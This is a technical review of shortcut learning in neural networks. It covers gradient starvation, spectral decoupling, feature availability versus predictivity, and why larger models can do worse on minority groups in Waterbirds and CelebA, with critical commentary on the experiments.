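The loss in the theorem is the logistic loss plus weight decay, (λ/2)‖θ‖². Without weight decay, the weights would grow forever on separable data and there would be no final response to study. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ* = (1/λ) Σₖ gₖyₖφₖ, a sum of the training examples weighted by the same factor g as before. The margins are then

uᵢ = (1/λ) Σₖ Mᵢₖgₖ, with M = US²Uᵀ.

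The entry Mᵢₖ is the kernel K(xᵢ, xₖ), with its sign reversed if the two examples have different labels. When an off-diagonal entry is nonzero, training on one example changes the margin of the other. These entries are all zero if all features are equally strong or if each example contains only one feature. The equations then separate, and Pezeshki and colleagues solve them exactly.

The theorem looks at a slight departure from the second case. There are two examples and two features, and a small positive number δ measures the coupling:

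u₁ = √(1 − δ²)·z₁ − δ·z₂,

u₂ = δ·z₁ + √(1 − δ²)·z₂.

If s₁² > s₂², then dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, so the stronger feature starves the weaker one.

Feature 1 appears mainly in example 1, but it is also weakly present in example 2, where it points to the correct label. Making feature 1 stronger raises z₁, which raises the margin of example 2 and lowers g₂. Feature 2 is learned mainly from example 2, so z₂ falls. Starvation therefore requires δ to be positive, meaning that the strong feature also helps classify the examples from which the weak one is learned. If δ were negative, feature 1 would push example 2 toward the wrong label, and by the same formula a stronger feature 1 would *increase* the response to feature 2.

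The result is narrower than the name "gradient starvation" suggests. The proof keeps only terms proportional to δ and covers a network whose hidden layers do not change. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it does not show that the network ever drops the weaker feature. It also compares the end states of different training problems, so it does not show which feature the network learns first. Pezeshki and colleagues state that the reasoning extends to more than two features, but do not prove it. They did check numerically that the effect persists under strong coupling. With δ = 0.6 and s₂ = 2, raising s₁ from 2 to 6 steadily lowered the response to feature 2.

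### Spectral decoupling

The theory suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call *spectral decoupling*. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs of the network (the "logits"):

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−uᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)².

Since f(xᵢ) = yᵢuᵢ, setting the gradient to zero now gives

Σᵢ (gᵢ − λuᵢ)·yᵢφᵢ = 0.

In an overparameterized network, the φᵢ are generally linearly independent, so every bracket must be zero and gᵢ = λuᵢ for each example. This condition doesn't involve the matrix M, so no example's margin depends on another's, and changing the strength of one feature doesn't affect the response to any other. All the margins are equal, at about 3.4 if λ is 0.01.

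Weight decay penalizes strong features less, because producing a response zⱼ adds zⱼ²/sⱼ² to the squared norm of the weights. The new penalty adds zⱼ² for every feature. Informally, a network midway through training can lower the loss on an example by responding more strongly to a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The stronger response also enlarges the outputs on all the other examples that contain the old feature, and the new penalty discourages this.

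The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the responses are only a rearrangement of the training margins. A model with equal margins does not necessarily use more features in the everyday sense. In the example with a common and a rare feature, a linear model has equal margins on class 1 only if it puts *no* weight on the rare feature, since any weight there would raise the margin of the examples that contain both. A network with trainable hidden layers could also reach a margin of 3.4 on every training example by using only a perfect shortcut. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalty helps real networks.

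### Colored MNIST and CelebA

The penalty restored the curved boundary on the crescents. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested it on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images that an attacker had slightly perturbed rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall.

In this version of Colored MNIST, the task is to tell whether a digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Color agrees with the label on 80% of the images in one part of the training set and 90% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images.

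| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, which compare the two parts of the training set, reached 67.1% and 68.7%. Spectral decoupling did about as well without using information about which part each image came from.

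The penalized network still used color. On images with no digit, only a color that indicated the wrong label, both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4%. The ordinary network was completely confident in these answers, while the penalized one was less confident. In the penalized network, a digit's shape could outweigh the color when both were present.

This is an odd test of starvation, though. Color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so the ordinary network's reliance on color isn't evidence of a bias. The penalized network was less accurate on the training images than a rule based on color alone would have been.

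Another problem is that Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all the methods on the test environment, where the color is reversed. For spectral decoupling, this led them to switch on the penalty only at step 450. They say the results should count only as a sign that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns. They also noticed that ordinary overfitting began at step 450, so it might be possible to decide when to switch on the penalty without using the test data.

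On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group distributionally robust optimization, which uses the gender labels during training, reached 87.8% on the worst group. This experiment used the penalty (λ/2)(f(x) − γ)², which pulls the outputs toward a target γ instead of zero. The researchers tuned λ and γ separately for each hair color, four parameters in all, and chose the values that gave the highest worst-group accuracy.

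This penalty may have corrected something other than starvation. The tuned targets were 0.44 for one class and 2.5 for the other, so the penalty could shift the balance between "blond" and "not blond" as well as change what the network learns. A shift toward "blond" would help the worst group, blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues' success with a new last layer also suggests that ordinary CelebA networks mostly learn the core feature but underweight it.

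### Tests by other researchers

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods using the same network and tuning procedure on each dataset. On CelebA, spectral decoupling had the highest accuracy averaged over groups, with 88.6% against 80.3% for ordinary training. But they found that gains on blond people came with losses on everyone else, and concluded that the methods were tilting predictions toward one class or the other. By the same measure, spectral decoupling made no real difference on a harder digit task with seven spurious features (41.3% against 42.0%) and helped slightly on questions about photographs (46.9% against 44.8%).

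The Colored MNIST result proved fragile. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) obtained only 49.8% accuracy with spectral decoupling from random initial weights, even though they tried five penalty strengths and used the test data to decide when to stop. Accuracy reached 65.5% when the penalty was applied after a period of ordinary training, which is consistent with its late start in the original experiment. It reached about 70% when the network began with varied features built by an earlier procedure. In another test, the network had initially learned only shape, and training it with spectral decoupling or any of five other methods made it rely more on color. This would be expected of spectral decoupling, because its penalty encourages a network to use every predictive feature, including spurious ones.

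A more direct test of starvation needs several features that all predict the label. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) extended the stacked images of the previous section to collages of four tiles, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to identify the class. The researchers trained 32 networks per method and reported the best accuracy on each tile when the other three were random:

| Tile | Trained with only this tile informative | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
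|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit (MNIST) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| House number (SVHN) | 89.7% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 77.4% | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| Photograph (CIFAR-10) | 68.7% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

The spectral decoupling penalty had no effect on the collages. This is the most damaging result for the method, because the collages are the purest case of the problem it was meant to solve. The penalty raised accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3% on photographs of people doing things in unusual places, and it had no effect on a test of transfer to paintings.

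The penalty gave mixed results on medical images. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue slides from a Helsinki hospital. With the simple penalty, accuracy on slides from a Dutch hospital was 9.5 percentage points higher than with weight decay. They then added a shortcut by blanking out small squares, mostly in images of benign tissue. The simple penalty did not help. The four-parameter version raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, but only after they tuned its parameters on the test set, and small changes to them removed much of the gain.

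In a third experiment, Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and added many negative images from a single hospital, which made an image's source a shortcut. The AUC fell by 0.065 with weight decay and by 0.067 with the penalty. They concluded that the benefits they saw came from robustness to differences in image quality, not from avoiding shortcuts.

Starvation has held up better as an explanation than the remedy has. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on textures learn from a few low-frequency components of the image and neglect many high-frequency ones that are more predictive together. Networks trained on images with the low frequencies removed did learn the high ones, so the presence of the low frequencies had somehow prevented this. Competition for the gradient would explain the result,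 but the experiment does not rule out other causes. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the term to transformers that learn syntax before meaning, and *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) extends it to models that neglect the weaker of two kinds of input.

### The chess book, and starvation as protection

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from Parascandolo and colleagues. A network learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can reach zero training loss either by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but only the first works on a board without arrows. One response is to provide several books with different markings, so that the network can learn which patterns hold in all of them. Pezeshki and colleagues reply that a single book already contains the information needed to play chess.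 They think learning the arrows is fine in itself, but that training then does not push the network to learn anything else.

Even if a training method got the network to learn both rules, the network would still need a way to choose between them when they disagreed, and nothing in the book shows which one to trust.

Starvation can be useful when new data resemble the training data. Both papers on its theory suggest that it might help explain why large networks generalize, because a network that concentrates on the dominant features ignores the peculiarities of individual examples that would otherwise lead it to overfit. Pezeshki and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and their experiments give it little support. On CIFAR-100, the penalty meant to reduce starvation slightly raised accuracy on ordinary test images, from 69.2% to 70.5%, although too large a penalty lowered it. Shah and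 colleagues' noisy-slab networks neglected the slabs but still memorized training examples.

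## Predictivity against availability: experiments that vary the two separately

Gradient starvation explains how learning one feature can slow a network's learning of another, but not why the network learns that feature first. When two features predict the label equally well, the network probably learns the more available one first, but availability is hard to measure without looking at which feature the network ends up using.

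### What a network encodes before training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how easily features could be recovered from networks before training. They generated images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colors, and ran them through convolutional networks with random weights. They then fitted a linear classifier to the upper-layer activations to predict each feature. Color was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture, in both architectures they tested.

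Next, they trained the networks on images in which two features each determined the label. The trained networks encoded color much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as before training. The less well encoded feature sometimes became harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

This ranking of colors, shapes and textures does not hold for every dataset. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape, so a texture's availability presumably depends on how it appears in the images.

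These image experiments measured what the networks encode, but a further experiment measured what a network's answers depend on. Each input had 32 bits. Half of them carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires an XOR computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did, from 50% to 100%. A five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The training set had only 256 examples, but they were enough to learn the hard feature, since the network relied on it when the easy one predicted the label poorly.

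### A generator with separate controls

A linear feature and an XOR feature differ in kind, so this experiment could not vary availability by degrees. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a generator that can vary it this way. The generator first draws a label y, which is +1 or −1, and then two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both are normally distributed with variance 1, and z_s has mean yμ_s while z_c has mean yμ_c. Within each class, their correlation is 0.6.

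The sign of z_s gives the right label with probability Φ(μ_s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the same formula holds for z_c. Predictivity is therefore set by choosing μ, with 1.28 giving 90% and 1.04 giving 85%.

The network sees neither number directly. Its input is a vector with 100 coordinates,

x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length one. The factors α_s and α_c are the *amplification* of the two features, and only their ratio matters. Amplification stands in for making a feature larger, more intense or more often repeated. Raising it does not change a feature's predictivity or remove any information, because a classifier can undo the scaling by adjusting its weights.

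The second control is *nesting*. The generator can pass a feature's contribution through one or more random network layers before adding it to the input. The trained network must undo those layers to recover the feature.

Because the features are continuous, even the best classifier sometimes follows the less predictive one, for instance when z_s is strongly positive and z_c is only slightly negative. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, it gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore test each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and calculate

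reliance = (2/n)·(|Σᵢ ŷᵢ·sign(z_s,i)| − |Σᵢ ŷᵢ·sign(z_c,i)|),

where n is the number of test points and the prediction ŷᵢ is 1 or 0. If the network is right wherever the two features agree, this equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of conflicting points on which it sides with the shortcut. For the optimal classifier in this example, q is about 16%.

*Shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. One of Hermann and colleagues' example networks had a bias of 0.53. By the formula above, the share of conflicting points it labeled according to the shortcut was about 27 percentage points higher than the optimal classifier's.

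### Availability, depth and nonlinearity

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, eight-layer ReLU networks favored the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favored the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Changing the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8 did not alter this result.

With the amplification ratio fixed at 64 and predictivity fixed at 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. In another test, with equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh activations had a larger bias than linear networks. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks stayed close to the optimal classifier.

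Networks also preferred a feature in plain form to one nested behind several random layers when both were amplified equally.

These networks were trained with squared error, which penalizes margins above one. The bias therefore does not depend on margins growing without bound, as they do under logistic loss.

### Larger objects and altered backgrounds

An amplification ratio of 64 is extreme, but features in images also differ in availability, to a lesser degree. Hermann and colleagues generated pictures with a circle, whose color encoded the shortcut, and a square, whose color encoded the core feature. They made the circle up to five times as large as the square. When the two features were equally predictive, the bias of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet50) toward the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on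 the circle more than the optimal classifier would, even when the circle was less predictive. Size may be one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object in front.

The researchers next trained the same architecture from scratch on 1,200 Waterbirds images. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell sharply, far more than it would for a Bayes-optimal classifier. CelebA showed a similar pattern with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature, although attractiveness is an odd core feature because it is the annotators' opinion.

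The comparison with the optimal classifier probably overstates the bias. That classifier is given the bird and the background, while the network must learn to recognize birds from 1,200 photographs. If the network could identify the bird in only 80% of photographs, it would be sensible to rely on a background that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

Changing the background directly gives better evidence. The researchers removed patches of the background, turned it gray, blurred it, added noise to it or enlarged the bird. Networks trained on the altered images classified more of the conflicting examples by the bird, although backgrounds matched labels as often as before. A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained on the birds, also responded to these changes. But blurring the background or removing most of it also makes land harder to tell from water, so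 some of these changes reduce the information in the background as well as its availability.

### The tangent-kernel theorems

Hermann and colleagues also use the NTK to analyze a very wide network with one hidden layer, on data whose two features are amplified by a₁ and a₂. They calculate the function the network learns, then rescale one feature in the data and calculate how well the new function overlaps with the old one. They treat a feature as more important to the network if rescaling it changes this overlap more. To compare the features, they take derivatives of the overlap with respect to each feature's scale, going to higher orders until the derivatives for the two features differ in size.

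In a linear network, the derivatives never differ. In a ReLU network, they first differ at the ninth order, where the difference is

5670·(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸·(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹.

The direction of the bias is therefore the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂).

A positive sign means a bias toward the more available feature, and a negative sign a bias toward the less available one. The network favors whichever feature has the larger product aμ, which is half the distance between the two class averages along that feature in the input. If the features are equally predictive, the one with the larger product is always the more amplified one.

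Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, so that μ is 1.28 and 1.04. The theory favors the shortcut once it is amplified more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24 times as much as the core feature. Between 1 and 1.24, it favors the core feature. The same calculation gives thresholds for weaker shortcuts:

| Predictivity of the shortcut | μ | Amplification needed to outweigh a core feature with predictivity 0.90 |
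|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 |
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 51 |

These thresholds give only the direction of the bias, so the last row does not mean that a network would rely on a feature barely better than chance instead of a 90% feature. In the theory, doubling the scale of one of two equally strong features reduces the overlap from 1 by only about two parts in ten million. The theorem therefore cannot explain the size of the bias in the experiments or its growth with depth.

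In addition to the NTK approximations, the theorem relies on replacing the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic function and on assuming that examples vary very little within each class. This small variation makes it hard to interpret μ as predictivity. In the generator, a feature has a predictivity of 0.90 because the two classes overlap. If the variation within classes shrinks toward zero, the overlap disappears and both features predict the label perfectly.

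This assumption also weakens the result for linear networks. Under it, the linear kernel has a single eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature can only multiply the learned function by a constant. That doesn't change the overlap score, so the score could not have detected a bias.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops the assumption of small variation. It models the data as clusters, with majority groups in the large clusters and minority groups in the small ones. For a linear network, the eigenfunctions are projections of the input onto fixed directions. Directions close to the averages of large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

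The large clusters also have more influence at the end of training. Suppose that the cluster averages are at right angles to one another and that cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data. Let mₖ be the distance of its average from the origin and V the average variance within clusters. Under squared error, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster k is

πₖmₖ / (V + πₖmₖ²).

If V is zero, the weight is 1/mₖ and cluster size makes no difference. If V is 0.1, two clusters at distance one that contain 45% and 5% of the data have weights of 0.82 and 0.33, so the larger cluster counts about two and a half times as much.

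A linear network can depend heavily on the majority pattern without depending on it more than the training data justify, so this result is consistent with the finding that linear networks have no availability bias. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are the best linear fit to the training data under squared error. For data from Hermann and colleagues' generator, that fit has the same decision boundary as the optimal classifier, which would explain why their linear networks came so close to it.

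Lim and colleagues also proved that a linear network trained with a very strong spectral-decoupling penalty learns the same boundary as one trained with squared error. In that limit, cluster size still influences the boundary.

### A game between training examples

The accounts so far describe either a shortcut's early advantage or the end of training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tried to model how features compete between those two stages.

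In their version of Colored MNIST, color matches the label on 90% of the images. Color had a head start over shape before any training. Grouping the images by color explained 25.43% of the variance in the pixels, while grouping them by digit class explained 16.61%. The gap between color and shape is much wider than these figures suggest, because the digit classes also differ in color. With a 90% match, color accounts for about 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3 percentage points, of the 16.61% explained by digit class. Shape therefore explains less than 1% of the pixel variance.

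The game starts once the network contains one subnetwork for the core feature and another for the shortcut. Each training example is a player, and its strategy is the subnetwork that its gradient mainly trains. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update. In each round, one example switches to the strategy with the higher average payoff, and a few examples switch at random.

The game has two stable outcomes: every example trains the core subnetwork, or every example trains the shortcut. Training the core subnetwork can give a higher payoff when every example does it, but training the shortcut gives a higher payoff in an evenly mixed population. Li and colleagues proved that training settles on the shortcut under full-batch gradient descent, where each payoff depends on the average of the whole training set. With small random batches, some batches contain mostly examples that train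 the core subnetwork. Those examples receive high payoffs, and training settles on the core feature if the training set is large enough.

The proof assumes that the two subnetworks share no neurons and that each example has exactly two possible directions, which are equally strong. It also counts examples by the size of their gradients, so its batches only approximate real ones.

The experimental support is thin. After full-batch training on Colored MNIST, the examples' gradients separated mainly by color, and after training with batches of 128 they separated mainly by digit class. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128, but color and label were linked in the same way in the test images as in the training images, so these accuracies are little help in measuring reliance on color. Full-batch training also makes only one update per pass through the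 data, which could explain part of the difference. Small batches don't always lead a network to use the harder feature, since Shah and colleagues' networks made no use of the slabs at any batch size they tried.

### Does availability explain anything?

If an "available" feature just means one that networks tend to use, then availability can't explain why a network used the background. This objection applies to Hermann and colleagues, who introduce availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than statistics alone would predict. In their first Waterbirds test, they observe that networks overuse the background and infer that it is more available.

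The problem is clearest in Li and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, which depends on the errors of the model being studied. They prove that every classifier that gets some answers right and some wrong has a shortcut relative to the core feature, by constructing the shortcut from the classifier's own predictions.

Lim and colleagues offer a formula that seems more independent. Let g be the list of labels that a feature assigns to a sample of training examples, and K the matrix of the network's tangent kernel on those examples. Then

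availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The value is high when examples with the same label in g have similar gradients. In all four datasets for which they report averages over five runs, the shortcut label had higher availability than the true label.

However, they chose the shortcut labels for photographs based on what the trained networks predicted. On Waterbirds, the "shortcut" was to call an image a waterbird only if it showed a waterbird on water. This nearly describes the network's behavior, so a match with the network's own kernel is not surprising. The gap was also small, at 0.015 with a reported spread of 0.045 (perhaps a misprint, since the spreads for other losses were below 0.01). The evidence from Colored MNIST is better because the shortcut label came from color alone and the gap was larger, at 0.098.

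The formula also fails to separate availability from predictivity, since measured availability rose when Lim and colleagues made the shortcut agree with the true label more often. A likely reason is that a real network's kernel changes during training and comes to reflect the labels. Hermann and colleagues argue that feature strength in the theory of gradient starvation also fails to separate the two.

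The formula also failed when there was more than one shortcut. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from random weights. The network first learned to call every bird a landbird, because most were, and only later relied on the background. The background label had lower availability than the true label throughout, yet the network's final predictions on the test set matched the background more closely.

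Availability can explain a network's choice if researchers measure or set it independently of that choice. Several of the experiments do this. Hermann and Lampinen ranked features by how well untrained networks encoded them, and the ranking matched the trained networks' preferences. Hermann and colleagues set amplification, nesting and object size themselves, and these changes might not have affected which features the networks used. Amplification also has a plausible mechanism, since larger inputs produce larger gradients for the weights applied to them.

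*Sometimes less is more* fixes availability in advance in a different way. Each feature is the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a string, and a longer string makes the feature less available. Random errors set its predictivity separately. On single features, transformers handled errors better than fully connected networks did, but handled longer strings worse. The same feature can therefore be more available to one architecture than to another, although the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

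In the first of two tests that combined several features, the data contained an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time and another of 6 to 12 bits whose predictivity ranged from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, so availability did not override predictivity in this test.

The second test combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with a longer one that was always right. Trained on 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more. When the weak features had only two bits each, the networks did not fail until the perfect feature had 14 bits. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the most available features were the most distracting. Shorter weak features may have helped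 because they also leave fewer irrelevant bits to search through.

Pretraining can also change which feature is more available. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats on images in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light. When the network started from random weights, it depended on color, and the shortcut label was more available early and late in training. When it started from ImageNet weights, it relied more on the animals themselves, and the true label was more available throughout.

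## Waterbirds and CelebA: why larger networks can do worse on minority groups

Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. Size can also matter because a network with enough parameters can use a shortcut and memorize the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured how model size affects errors on the smallest groups in CelebA and Waterbirds when training gives those groups more weight.

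They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups contributed equally to the total loss. On CelebA, this gives each blond man about 52 times the weight of each non-blond woman. Gender no longer predicts hair color in the weighted data, because blond people make up half the weight within each gender. A model therefore gains nothing from using gender unless it can fit the exceptions some other way.

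### Widening a network on CelebA and Waterbirds

For CelebA, the researchers trained a ResNet10, a small image classifier, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, applied a random matrix and a ReLU to its output to get random features, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They varied the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. The Waterbirds result is therefore about a model with only one trained layer.

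| Training | Worst-group test error, CelebA | Worst-group test error, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Upweighted, zero training error | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Not upweighted, any size | Over 50% | About 44% |

The best small models did not fit all their training data, with worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. As size increased, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose. The worst group on CelebA, blond men, is small, but a gap of 35 percentage points is far larger than the sampling error.

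Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, even though average error fell to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. Large upweighted models did about as badly on the worst group as models trained without upweighting. Increasing model size thus removed the benefit of upweighting, rather than making models trained without it worse.

These experiments do not show that the large models used gender or the background. A network that memorizes 1,387 photographs of blond men might fail on new ones simply because it learned little from those photographs.

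### A simulation with two controls

Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they could remove the spurious feature. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, each either +1 or −1. The input contains 100 core coordinates, each equal to y plus Gaussian noise, and 100 spurious coordinates, each equal to a plus Gaussian noise. There are 3,000 training examples.

The first control is the majority fraction, the share of examples with a = y, which is usually 90%. The second is the ratio of core noise variance to spurious noise variance, usually 100 to 1. Averaging the 100 core coordinates reduces their noise variance from 100 to 1, so the sign of the average is wrong for about 16% of examples. The average of the spurious coordinates almost always has the same sign as a.

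The researchers trained random-feature models with the minority groups upweighted, as on Waterbirds. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models leveled off at around 55%. When they replaced the spurious coordinates with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. This is good evidence that the spurious feature caused the harm in the simulation.

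Raising the majority fraction increased worst-group error at all model sizes, but more so in large models. Making the spurious coordinates less noisy increased worst-group error in large models and barely affected small ones. When the groups were equally common, or when the core coordinates were less noisy than the spurious ones, large models did better on the worst group than small ones. Average error fell with model size in every case.

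### The cost of memorizing

A model that fits all 3,000 examples must memorize the ones its main feature misclassifies. The core feature misclassifies about 16% of all examples, or 480. The spurious feature misclassifies the minority groups, which contain 300 examples when the majority fraction is 90% and 600 when it is 80%. Using the spurious feature therefore requires less memorization than using the core feature at 90%, but more at 80%.

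To turn this into a theorem, Sagawa and colleagues simplified each example to one core number, one spurious number and N coordinates of pure noise with total variance σ². When N is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal. Adding α times one example's noise vector to the weights changes the output on that example by about ασ² and has almost no effect on any other, so the model can memorize examples one at a time. Raising an example's margin by s this way adds s²/σ² to the squared norm of the weights.

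Memorization increases the norm, so the max-margin (minimum-norm) solution that gradient descent approaches avoids it where it can. The proof compares two ways of giving every example a margin of at least one:

- **Using the spurious feature.** A weight of 1.31 on this feature is enough for every majority example. It gives minority examples margins as low as −1.58, so each needs a boost of about 2.6 from memorization. The squared norm is then about 1.7 + 6.8·m/σ², where m is the number of minority examples.
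- **Using the core feature.** If the core noise has a variance of at least one, at least 16% of all examples need some memorization, whatever the weight on the feature. The squared norm is at least a constant times n/σ², where n is the total number of examples.

If m is small enough compared with n, using the spurious feature gives the smaller norm. The full proof also covers models that combine the two features. It shows that the minimum-norm solution substantially memorizes at most one in 200 majority examples, so it must use the spurious feature.

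The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one, a core variance of at least one, and small enough values of σ² and the spurious variance. Under these conditions, if N is large enough, worst-group test error is at least two-thirds with high probability. With no noise coordinates, an upweighted model can have a worst-group error below one quarter at the same majority fraction. This result assumes unlimited data, a core variance of one, and a spurious feature without noise.

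A ratio of 2,000 to 1 is far more extreme than the 9 to 1 in the simulation, but the same reasoning gives an estimate for milder cases. Suppose that the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal and the spurious feature has no noise. The minimum-norm solution then minimizes, almost exactly, the sum of the squared amounts by which the two features leave margins short of one. Solving this numerically for 3,000 examples gives:

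| Minority examples | Estimated worst-group error |
|---|---|
| 300 | 58% |
| 600 | 39% |
| 1,500 | 16% |

The first estimate is close to the 55% in the simulation. Reliance on the spurious feature falls gradually as the minority grows, rather than switching suddenly at 480, because the best solution uses both features. Even if the model could use only one feature, the break-even point would be closer to 400 than 480, because it depends on how far each example falls short as well as on how many do.

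The argument depends on the core feature being noisier than the spurious one. This condition is less obviously met in Waterbirds, where species determines the label, although a fixed pretrained network may extract the species imperfectly. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold. Networks can also rely on a shortcut when another feature predicts the label perfectly and there are no examples they need to memorize.

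### Why upweighting stops working and subsampling does not

An example with a large margin u has an influence on a gradient step close to e^(−u). Giving the example a weight c changes this to c·e^(−u), which equals e^(−(u − log c)), so upweighting has the same effect as reducing the margin by log c. Blond men in CelebA get 52 times the weight of non-blond women, which reduces their margins by about 3.9 relative to those of non-blond women. On separable data the margins grow without limit, so this fixed reduction matters less and less, and the model's parameters approach the same max-margin direction with or without upweighting. If the model cannot separate the data, some loss always remains, and the example weights affect where training ends.

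Upweighting still changes the path to the solution, so it can help if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images and two with 10. Under ordinary training, it learned to distinguish the two common classes from each other by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other at step 183. With upweighting, it made progress on all three distinctions together, by about step 70.

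They explain this with a simplified model trained on squared error. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the singular value for telling rare classes apart is about √R times smaller. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency makes the learning times roughly equal without changing the final solution. The experiment involved rare classes but no shortcut, so it supports only the part of the account about timing.

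Results with larger models fit this pattern. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models until training loss was almost zero. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, they upweighted the rarer class or sampled it more often. Worst-group accuracy fell as training went on and ended no higher than without balancing. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent most of this drop.

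Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Unlike upweighting, it changes how much memorization each feature requires. In the simulated dataset, it would leave 300 majority and 300 minority examples. A classifier using only the spurious feature would still misclassify 300 examples, but one using only the core feature would now misclassify only about 95.

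On CelebA, subsampling keeps 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small upweighted network, trained on all the images, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. On subsampled data, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. On Waterbirds, however, LaBonte and colleagues found that discarding images to balance only the two classes lowered worst-group accuracy, because it removed many of the few landbirds on water.

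Strong weight decay can also prevent a large model from fitting every example. When Sagawa and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1, large models trained with upweighting had lower worst-group error but higher average error. On CelebA and in the simulation, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error. Stronger weight decay did not help models trained without upweighting.

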